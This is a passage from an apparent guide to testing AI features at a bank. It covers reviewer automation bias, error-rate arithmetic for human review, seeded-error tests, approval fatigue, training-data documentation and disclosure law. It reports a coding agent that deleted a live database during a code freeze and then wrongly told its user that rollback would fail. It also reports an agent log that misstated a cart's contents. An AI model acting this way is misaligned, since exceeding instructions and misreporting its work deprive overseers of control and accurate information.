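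Noticing the error is harder, largely because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Psychologists described it in aviation decades ago. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a medical experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these rates may not apply to a real product.

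Dissanayake and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, in which 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a planted fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 faults, or 39 percent. People who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57 percent and those who rated themselves beginners fixed 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

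Participants were also confident in most of the tasks where they missed the fault, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43. The bank therefore can't find out whether review works by asking reviewers how confident they are. Time spent was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the difference must be the time it takes to fix a fault.

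Reviewers' willingness to override a system can change after launch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. A bank that measures how often its reviewers disagree with Feature B in the first month should measure it again after six months.

A reviewer who changes her mind after seeing an AI's output may have been right the first time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure didn't make wrong switches more common, but it seems to have made the resulting estimates less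 accurate.

### People and models together

People working with AI tend to do worse than whichever of the two does better alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) put the average loss at 0.23 standard deviations across 370 comparisons, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39. For decisions alone, excluding creative work, the loss was 0.27. The combination still did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone.

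The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, combining them brought a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two. When the AI outperformed people, there was a loss of 0.54. One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same screen and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
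| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Their averages come from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. The pattern may now matter more than the averages, because better models will outperform the reviewer on more tasks. The bank should have its reviewers decide a few hundred old files without Feature B to see which row of that table they are closer to.

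In a newer analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because they made different mistakes. That benefit comes from pooling separate judgements, but Feature B's reviewers see its recommendation before forming their own view. The bank could hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own decision. This would take longer and wouldn't remove the problem, which occurred in *Stuck on Suggestions* even though the experts made their own estimates first.

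*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. The researchers could do little better than chance at telling from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's assessments. The doctors were therefore probably not copying the assessments wholesale, but this comparison can't show how many wrong ones they would have caught. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased model responses markedly reduced the benefit.

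*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most research on oversight is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. This is another reason for the bank to collect its own figures.

### When review lowers the error rate

Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and f the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Without review, the error rate is e. With review, it is e(1 − d) + f(1 − e), which adds the errors reviewers miss to the ones they introduce. The second figure is lower than the first only if

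d × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose Feature B is wrong 4 percent of the time, instead of the 10 percent assumed in the test of explanations. Of 5,000 recommendations a month, 200 are wrong and 4,800 are right. Reviewers who catch 40 percent of the errors correct 80 and miss 120. If they also overturn 5 percent of the correct recommendations, they add 240 errors, and the bank ends up with 360 wrong decisions instead of the 200 it would have without review.

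The table keeps the catch rate at 40 percent and varies the other two figures.

| Feature B's error rate | Correct ones overturned | Errors without review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 200 | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| 4% | 1% | 200 | 120 | 48 | 168 |
| 1% | 5% | 50 | 30 | 248 | 278 |
| 1% | 1% | 50 | 30 | 50 | 80 |

Reviewers who overturn 1 percent of correct recommendations are useful when Feature B is wrong 4 percent of the time but harmful when it is wrong 1 percent of the time. They do net harm once they overturn more than about 1.7 percent of correct recommendations at the higher error rate, or more than 0.4 percent (20 files out of 4,950) at the lower one. A team that improves its model should therefore measure its reviewers again.

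Reviewers can do much better than chance and still overturn more right recommendations than wrong ones. In the first row, they are eight times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one, but there are 24 right ones for every wrong one, so they overturn three right recommendations for each wrong one.

The condition treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. If catching an error saves C and wrongly overturning an output costs K, review is worthwhile when d × e × C is greater than f × (1 − e) × K, ignoring the reviewers' pay. In the first row of the table, the reviewers correct 80 errors and add 240, so each correction has to save more than three times what a mistaken override costs. At a 1 percent error rate, it has to save more than twelve times that cost.

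The bank can reduce the harm from mistaken overrides by sending a file to a second, more senior person whenever a reviewer disagrees with the system. A mistaken override then delays the applicant by a day instead of denying them a loan. The bank can also limit which files people review. Suppose the 1,000 files closest to the pass mark contain 150 of the 200 errors. If reviewers see only those files, and still correct 40 percent of the errors and wrongly override 5 percent of the correct decisions, they correct 60 errors and add about 43. The total falls from 200 to about 183, whereas reviewing all 5,000 files raised it to 360. Reviewers also have five times as long for each file, which should improve both rates. However, the other 4,000 applicants would get fully automated decisions, which the GDPR allows only in limited circumstances.

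### Planting known errors

The bank can estimate its own reviewers' catch rate with a seeded-error test, in which it places recommendations it knows to be wrong in their queue. It could plant 50 among a month's 5,000 files and count how many the reviewers correct. If they correct 20, the estimated catch rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 28 to 54 percent.

That range is wide but may be enough for a decision. With a catch rate of 54 percent and a model that is wrong 4 percent of the time, reviewers can still overturn no more than about 2.3 percent of correct recommendations. If they overturn 5 percent, the review fails at either end of the range. To estimate how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations, the bank can ask two experienced lenders to judge every file on which a reviewer overruled Feature B, mixed with files on which the reviewer agreed,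 without telling them who decided what.

The planted errors have to be ones that a careful person could find in the file, such as a debt that Feature B counted twice or a monthly income that it treated as weekly. A borrower who defaulted because he fell ill two years later would be unsuitable, since nothing in his file pointed to it. The 50 should vary in difficulty roughly as real errors do, because reviewers might catch all the double-counted debts and none of the subtler mistakes.

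People become less watchful when errors are rare, so planting errors can make them more watchful than usual. If Feature B is wrong 1 percent of the time, 50 planted cases double the number of errors that month. Results from Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that attention may fade quickly. When a hidden fault came directly after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, the bank would do better to spread 50 cases over five months than to put them all in one week, and to treat the result as optimistic.

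The same study gives a reason to show reviewers their results. Participants saw theirs after three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they resolved rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Some of that increase probably came from practice with the tools.

No applicant should be worse off because of the test. The planted files should be copies of closed applications with the identifying details changed, because if the bank altered the recommendation on a live application and the reviewer missed it, a real person would lose a loan. The software should block any letter or payment that results from the planted files, and the bank needs to keep these files out of its statistics and the data for the next model. It also has to allow for the extra work, about eight hours for 50 files, so that real applicants don't wait longer.

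Reviewers should know that the bank plants errors, though not which files contain them. Managers shouldn't use the results to rank individuals. If six reviewers share the 50 cases, each sees about eight, and someone who catches three of eight could have a true catch rate from about 14 to 69 percent. A reviewer who fears being ranked may also start rejecting anything that looks odd, and so overturn more correct recommendations.

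The bank can do all this before release by running Feature B alongside its existing process for a month, without acting on the reviewers' decisions.

### Agents that ask for permission

An agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, often pauses to ask its user for approval. Mitchell and colleagues write that this tends to lead to approval fatigue, where people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

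Suppose Feature A issues 6,000 refunds a month, 12 of which break the rules, and a supervisor has to approve every one. She would approve about 500 requests for each one she ought to refuse. If the refund tool's code handles everything under €20 and she sees only the 300 larger requests, she gets about ten a day and has time to open the account behind each. The bank can log how long she takes. If the typical approval takes two seconds, nobody is reading the requests, even if the policy requires it.

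The person also needs accurate information at that moment. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates a web browser and needs approval before any irreversible action. One participant had it put food in an online shopping cart. The agent's log listed three items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Feature A's approval screen should therefore take the amount and the payment history from the bank's ledger, not from the assistant's summary.

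A better screen may not be enough for people to catch an agent's errors reliably. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with twelve people. Participants found errors faster than with the old screen but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably.

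Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important steps, rotating overseers before they tire, training them to recognise fatigue, and maintaining their skill at the underlying work. These are proposals from a position paper, based on research into older kinds of automation. The bank can test these measures on its own staff by planting forbidden refunds, connected to the dummy ledger, among the approval requests.

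### The value of undo

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts.

Lemkin's override was an instruction that nothing in the software enforced. He also had an undo, but nearly didn't use it because the agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work in this case. He tried anyway and recovered the data. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but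 not act.

The bank should find out what it can undo by running a drill, never by asking the assistant. An engineer pays 20 dummy refunds, a member of the night shift reverses them using only the written instructions, and a third person compares the ledger with a copy from before the test. The item passes if the ledger matches the copy and the reversal took less than an agreed time.

An undo is most useful where people are bad at spotting errors in advance, because it lets them act once the damage is visible. The bank can sometimes create one by adding a delay. If each refund stays pending for 24 hours, the bank can cancel a bad batch in the morning without asking customers to return money they have already spent. Customers wait a day longer, which is reasonable for a large refund but perhaps not for one of €5.

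### Article 14 and the right to contest

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and intervene. The article also calls for a stop button or a similar way to halt the system safely. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duties in both articles are among those postponed for high-risk systems.

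Neither article sets a catch rate, so a bank could buy a good screen, train its staff about automation bias, and still have reviewers who miss most errors. Awareness alone doesn't seem to prevent this. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had heard that the checks were incomplete but still missed most of the hidden faults. Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public could then review and reject the plan. A bank has no electorate, but it can still require evidence by making the seeded-error test a blocking item.

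One could reply that human decision-makers do more than catch errors. A declined applicant can argue with a person, offer facts that the form had no box for, and later hold somebody to account. When the GDPR permits a fully automated decision based on a contract or consent, it protects this interest by giving the person affected the right to demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. These rights would matter even if Feature B made fewer mistakes than any employee.

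The case for human review is stronger for appeals than for routine checks by someone who has ten minutes and a score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which assigns responsibility to a person who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. A hurried reviewer hardly meets that description. The manager who set her workload and chose the model comes closer, so the checklist should name that manager as responsible for the review's results.

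Appeals also have a much better ratio of errors corrected to errors added. Suppose 100 declined applicants appeal in a month and the bank was wrong about 30 of them. If reviewers again catch 40 percent of the wrong refusals and overturn 5 percent of the correct ones, they would correct 12 errors and add three or four. They would have to overturn more than 17 percent of the correct refusals to add more errors than they corrected. The catch rate should be higher than 40 percent, since applicants have a reason to point out the mistake and may bring a document that proves it.

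An appeal helps only people who know there is a decision to appeal. Rite Aid didn't tell customers about its face recognition and instructed staff not to reveal it. The bank's item should therefore require the refusal letter to include instructions for appealing, someone other than the first reviewer to decide the appeal within a set number of days, and the product team to receive a monthly count of appeals and reversals. If hardly anyone appeals, the team should check whether applicants understood the letter before concluding that Feature B was right about them.

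## What to record about training data

Before release, the bank has to check the old loan records that Feature B was trained on, because a fault in them can affect every application. An applicant who appeals can correct a wrong figure in her own file but not in those records, and the employee who hears her appeal probably won't look at them.

### Five kinds of data

A product team has to separate five kinds of data behind a feature, because it can look up some of them and can only ask about others. People often call all five "training data".

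| Kind | Example at the bank | What the bank can find out itself | What it has to ask the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's training data | The text that Feature A's language model learned from | Very little | Sources, licences, personal data, and the date the data ends |
| Fine-tuning data | 5,000 sample conversations, if the bank uses them to adjust the model | Who wrote each one, from what material and under what contract | Whether the supplier keeps a copy or trains other models on it |
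| Retrieval corpus | The help pages | Who wrote each page and when someone last checked it | Whether the supplier stores the pages it receives |
| Test data | September's customer emails | Where the messages came from and who labelled the replies | Whether the model trained on the same material |
| Customer data collected in use | Transcripts, and reviewers' decisions on loans | What it stores, for how long, and what customers agreed to | Whether the supplier trains on the transcripts |

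Fine-tuning means training a bought model further on a smaller set of examples. Feature A can work without fine-tuning, but many teams try it when a model's tone or format is wrong. Feature B has no supplier, so the last column doesn't apply to it.

The same material can end up in more than one row. The help pages are public, so the supplier may have trained its model on last year's version. The assistant could then quote the old overdraft fee even after the bank has corrected the page. If the team fine-tunes the model on September's emails and later tests it on the same emails, the result will look good but won't show how well the model handles new ones.

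Some suppliers won't answer every one of these questions. When a supplier refuses, the bank should record the question, the date and the refusal, because a blank entry could also mean that nobody asked.

### A datasheet for Feature B

A datasheet is a structured record of why and how someone made a dataset, what it contains and what people should not use it for. Gebru and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the idea because machine learning had no standard way of documenting data. They hoped it would help engineers choose suitable datasets and avoid unwanted bias. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists the seven groups of questions that a datasheet covers. A short one for Feature B, with invented answers, might look like this:

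| Group | Entry |
|---|---|
| Motivation | The bank kept these records to manage loans. It now uses them to estimate whether an applicant will repay in full. |
| Composition | 300,000 applications for personal loans, 2018 to 2022. Staff approved 210,000 and declined 90,000. Only the approved ones have a repayment result. |
| Collection | Applicants stated their income and debts. A credit bureau supplied their credit history. Until 2019, branch staff typed in paper forms. |
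| Cleaning and labelling | "Repaid" means repaid in full by the end of the loan, or within a year of it for borrowers who took a payment holiday in 2020. |
| Permitted uses | Personal loans of up to €25,000. Not for mortgages, business loans or setting interest rates. |
| Distribution | The credit risk team only. |
| Upkeep | The head of credit data, by name, checks the datasheet each March and after any change in lending rules. |

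The composition entry matters most. Training software commonly needs a result for every row, so an engineer will drop the 90,000 declined applications early on, and the rest of the team may never hear about it. Nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid, because the bank never lent to them. Of the 210,000 borrowers, 92 percent repaid. If the bank had lent to all 300,000 applicants, the share who repaid would have been between 64 percent, if none of the declined applicants repaid, and 94 percent, if all of them did. The bank's records can't narrow that range, so the bank can't use them to check whether it was right to refuse these people.

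The gap also weakens tests that the bank runs on old files. One checklist item looks at past borrowers who repaid and compares how often Feature B would decline recent immigrants and everyone else. Suppose 6,000 recent immigrants applied, and staff approved only the 2,400 with the strongest files, of whom 2,280 repaid. Feature B could pass the test by treating those 2,280 fairly, even if it would wrongly decline most of the 3,600 applicants whom staff turned down.

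Counting every refusal as a default would supply the missing repayment outcomes but train the model to copy the old refusals. The bank could buy credit records for refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, although people who found another lender may be better risks than those who didn't. The most direct method is to lend small sums to a random sample of applicants just below the pass mark.

Suppose the bank normally requires an 80 percent chance of repayment, but lends to 400 people whose chance Feature B estimates at 70 to 80 percent. If 340 of them repay, the true rate for such people is probably between 81 and 88 percent, and the bank has been refusing customers who meet its standard. The other 60 default, which costs the bank money and damages the borrowers' credit records, so the loans have to be small.

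The problem recurs after release. Each refusal based on Feature B's advice leaves another applicant without a repayment record, so the next version of the model will learn only from people the bank approved with the current version's help.

### Model cards, public summaries and component lists

Three other documents contain some of the same information as a datasheet. A model card describes what a trained model is for, how its makers trained and tested it, and where it performs badly. Feature B's card would give the model's error rate for each group of applicants, which a datasheet can't contain because the errors depend on the model. The card should also mention the 90,000 missing results, since staff who use the model may never open the datasheet.

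A public training summary is a supplier's description of the training data for a model that many companies use. Suppliers write it for outsiders such as copyright holders and keep it general.

A machine-readable component list, sometimes called an AI bill of materials, records the models, datasets and software packages in a product, with their versions and licences. If the credit bureau tells the bank that the bureau's records from March 2021 were faulty, an engineer can search the bank's lists and find every affected feature in minutes. But the lists have no place to describe how branch staff recorded income in 2018.

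### Do records change what engineers do?

The best experiment on datasheets, reported in Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020; journal version 2021), is small, with 23 machine learning engineers. Boyd gave them a brief from a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted face recognition to identify repeat thieves and, eventually, "suspicious behavior". They also got 171 photographs of faces, of which 71 percent appeared to show men and 89 percent white people. Boyd randomly chose 11 of the engineers to receive a datasheet as well. All 23 thought aloud while they worked for about 25 minutes. Boyd then interviewed them and asked directly about ethical or legal problems only at the end.

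Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before the interview, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets had no effect, a gap at least this large in their favour would still occur about 15 percent of the time. The datasheet also stated that the photographs came from a mostly white and male source, so some engineers may have learned of the problem from it. That would still be a kind of success, because a datasheet is meant to pass on what the people who collected the data knew. Ten of the 11 opened it without encouragement, although three remarked on its length and set it aside for a while.

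By the end of the interview, 22 of the 23 participants had named at least one ethical problem. The other participant had a datasheet but hadn't opened it. Boyd suggests that simply asking engineers about ethical problems may help a lot, and adding the question to a checklist takes almost no effort.

The experiment is weaker evidence about decisions. The four engineers who considered replacing the dataset all had a datasheet, but one engineer without a datasheet considered the stronger step of stopping the project. Boyd had too few unprompted decisions to compare the groups, and the participants worked without a real product, a deadline or a manager.

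Model cards have far more data behind them, mostly about whether people fill them in. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 43 percent had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords that indicated each section:

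| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

A completed section may still omit what a buyer needs. Only a third of the training sections discussed the training data, while others covered settings such as batch size. Software apparently generated about 85 percent of the environmental sections from a template.

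*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports different results for a later sample of 100 cards. More than 90 percent covered evaluation metrics, but only about 20 percent covered interpretability. The two samples differ too much to tell whether cards have improved. In both, developers described how they built a model more often than they explained its weaknesses or how it works.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding detailed cards increases downloads. One of them wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each, and the team compared downloads with those of 92 similar models. Weekly downloads rose by 29 percent in one batch of 16 models (95 percent confidence interval, 11 to 48 percent). They rose by about 2 percent in the other batch of 26 models, the same as in the comparison group. The researchers think the Thanksgiving holiday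 may have hidden an effect in that batch.

More downloads would mean that cards make a model more attractive, not that people use it more carefully. A card that listed serious weaknesses might be most useful if it reduced downloads. None of these studies followed a team to release and found that a record changed what the team shipped.

The bank therefore shouldn't treat a completed datasheet as enough to pass. A better checklist item would require staff to say which decision the datasheet changed, or why it changed none. For Feature B, an acceptable answer might be that the bank has started the lending experiment and that a second person reviews every applicant just below the pass mark until the results come in.

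### What suppliers disclose

Suppliers now disclose less about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, and training data was among the topics companies were most secretive about. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators and added new companies, but some companies did stop publishing facts they used to disclose.

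None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A bank that chooses a model by its benchmark scores can't rule out that the answers were in the training data, which is another reason for the bank to write its own test questions.

The scores ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues found that the differences mostly reflect how highly each company prioritizes transparency, so a bank can reasonably require disclosure when it compares suppliers.

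Downloading an open model wouldn't solve the problem of missing training-data information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. However, Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

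### Legal duties to document data

Article 10 of the AI Act sets requirements for the data behind high-risk systems, and the bank will have to meet them for Feature B once the postponed duties apply. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*). Providers must also identify gaps in their data and how to address them. The 90,000 missing results are such a gap, so the datasheet would give the bank a head start on this requirement.

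Shen and colleagues point out that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model, because engineers can give more weight to a group's records when there are few of them. Extra weight could help Feature B with the 2,400 recent immigrants who got loans, but there would still be no results for the 3,600 who didn't.

For Feature A, the relevant duty falls on the supplier. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the six-page template that the European Commission published in July 2025. It has three sections:

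- general information about the provider, the model and the types of data
- a list of data sources, including public and private datasets, material collected from websites, user data and synthetic data (which AI models or other software generated)
- how the provider respected copyright holders' objections to data mining and removed illegal content

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reports a search for every training-data summary published by 12 January 2026. The search found five, of which four passed the paper's assessment and one, for Microsoft's Phi model, failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The European Commission could not enforce the duty to publish until 2 August 2026. Suppliers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began.

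Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind generative AI systems they have offered to the public since January 2022. The summary must cover twelve categories of information, by the count in Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

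The first training-data disclosures were vague. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure, which lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A copyright holder can't tell from it whether OpenAI used her work. PYMNTS found Anthropic's disclosure similarly general.

Shen and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They say the penalty in California is at most $2,500 per violation, while an honest disclosure could provoke a far more expensive copyright or privacy suit. They also argue that more detailed summaries would still not meet the needs of some of the people they are meant for. Someone checking whether a model was trained on her data needs a way to look it up, and an auditor judging whether the data is representative needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. No law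 they examined gives individuals a way to look up their data.

AB 2013 could apply to the bank itself. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026* notes that the law also covers businesses that substantially modify a public generative system. If the bank fine-tunes Feature A's model and serves customers in California, it should find out whether it has to publish its own summary. Feature B doesn't generate content, so the law doesn't cover it.

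### Westlaw's headnotes and ROSS Intelligence

The start-up ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, ROSS hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters sued because the memo writers had used its headnotes for many of the questions. Headnotes are short statements of points of law that the company's editors write for its database, Westlaw.

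On 29 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright. She also held that ROSS's use of them was not fair use, the US exception that permits some unlicensed copying, because ROSS meant to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this is the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

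A provenance record lists where each item in a dataset came from. For ROSS, an entry reading "25,000 memos, written by LegalEase under contract" would have shown no problem. The record would have been useful only if someone had asked what material the writers were using. ROSS didn't dispute on appeal that it was responsible for the contractor's copying, so an entry that names only the contractor offers little protection.

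Checking the memos for copied headnotes would have taken little work. The ruling concerns 2,243 headnotes. If each went into a different memo, about 9 percent of the memos contained a copied headnote, and comparing 50 random memos with Westlaw would have given a 99 percent chance of finding at least one.

Even a perfect record wouldn't have made the copying lawful, and Thomson Reuters could have used it as evidence. But a team that knows from its records which items a contractor copied can remove them before training, which is much easier than removing their influence from a finished model. It can also make a claim against a contractor who promised original work. The bank faces the same risk if it fine-tunes Feature A, because the people it pays to write 5,000 sample conversations might paraphrase a rival bank's help pages.

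The ruling doesn't settle whether Feature A's supplier trained its model lawfully. ROSS's tool only returned existing passages, whereas a language model writes new text, and few of the works it was trained on compete with it as Westlaw competed with ROSS's tool. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) also argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. The bank can't resolve these questions by keeping better records, so it should settle in the contract who pays if a court rules against the supplier.

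### Objections to keeping records

Suppliers mainly object that a detailed account of their data would give away trade secrets. xAI has challenged AB 2013 on this ground and also argues that the law compels speech. Orr reports that a federal court in California rejected the challenge in March 2026 and that xAI has appealed. The objection has some force against publication, since a good selection of data is expensive to assemble and easy to imitate. It is much weaker against answering a customer's questions under a confidentiality agreement, and it doesn't apply to the bank's own datasheet, which only the bank, auditors and regulators need to see.

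Goodwin's *California's AB 2013* (2025) notes that developers who build on other people's datasets and models may have no feasible way to find out whether the material contains personal data or who licensed it. That is a good reason to allow "unknown" as an entry. An "unknown" entry is also useful to the bank, which would be unwise to rely heavily on a model when nobody can say where its data came from.

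Each model card in the Hugging Face experiment took 40 minutes, and Blankvoort and colleagues note that small research teams managed to produce good public summaries. Feature B's datasheet would take longer, perhaps several days, because someone has to find out what branch staff did in 2018. It will take even longer if the bank waits until those staff have left.

Records also go out of date. Deng and colleagues found that documentation has become more routine in industry but that teams struggle to maintain it as models change. Software can help by recounting the rows at each release, comparing the dataset with the version the datasheet describes, and stopping the release if they differ.

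Software can't supply the reasons for choices about the data, and Orr thinks most records lack them. He argues that people assemble datasets by trial and error, then document the result as a tidy plan that nobody could have questioned. For example, the entry "2018 to 2022" in Feature B's datasheet doesn't explain why the data starts in 2018. The team may have chosen that year because older records were unreadable, or because leaving out an earlier run of defaults made the model look better. A reader can challenge the choice only if the datasheet gives the reason and the alternatives that the team rejected.

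The last objection is that datasets are often far too large for anyone to check by hand, as *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) warns. A computer can count all 300,000 of Feature B's rows in seconds. For a language model's training text, people can read a random sample and apply the rule of three, as they would with conversations. If they read 3,000 documents and find no medical records, at most about one document in 1,000 contains them. That could still be a million documents in a collection of a billion, so a sample is useful for describing what is common in the data. Only the supplier can search the whole collection, which is necessary to find out whether it contains a particular customer's letter.

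## Whether checklists change what teams do

By now the bank could have a few dozen checklist items on output, explanations, override and data. Its staff will need weeks to answer them, which is a waste if the list doesn't change what the bank releases. Hospitals have tested whether checklists change patient outcomes, but researchers who study AI teams have mostly asked whether developers find them easy to use.

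### The argument for a checklist

A checklist prevents a failure only if four things are true:

1. Somebody knows about the failure in advance and can put it as a question.
2. The failure happens because people overlook something, not because they decide to accept it.
3. The person answering looks before ticking the box.
4. A "no" changes what happens next.

The outdated overdraft fee meets all four conditions. Everyone at the bank knows that help pages go out of date, and nobody wants last year's fee on one. If the page's owner checks it against the price list and finds the old fee, she can correct it in two minutes. But a manager may know that nobody has tested Feature B on recent immigrants and want to launch anyway because a competitor launched last week. He would learn nothing new from a checklist item about whether the team has run that test.

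Each premise can also be only partly true, and the losses compound. If each one independently held for 80 percent of the failures a checklist was meant to prevent, the checklist would prevent about 41 percent of them.

### Deaths and complications in surgery

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which an operating team goes through at three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the operation, and checks whether she has had her antibiotics and whether anyone has counted the sponges. Team members introduce themselves by name and role. Hardly anyone disputes these steps, but busy teams sometimes miss them.

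Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, followed about 3,700 patients before eight hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist and 4,000 afterwards. The hospitals were in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and the complication rate from 11 to 7 percent. The share of patients who received all six safety steps the researchers tracked rose from 34 to 57 percent.

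These hospitals had no comparison group, so any other improvement over the same months would look like an effect of the checklist. Staff also knew researchers were watching. Staff still missed at least one of the six steps for 43 percent of patients, so it is a little hard to believe that the steps alone nearly halved the number of deaths.

The largest test of the checklist, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), found a much smaller effect. Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20 percent decrease to a 3 percent increase,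 so Ontario's checklists may have saved a useful number of lives, but they almost certainly didn't halve deaths.

Defenders of the checklist made several replies. Leape (2014), in *The Checklist Conundrum*, thought the most likely explanation was that many teams weren't really using the checklist. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, which gave them a reason to report high use, and they reported using it nearly every time. Three months is also a short time for a team to change its habits. And Ontario's death rate before the checklist was lower than the rate in the eight hospitals after it, which left less room to improve.

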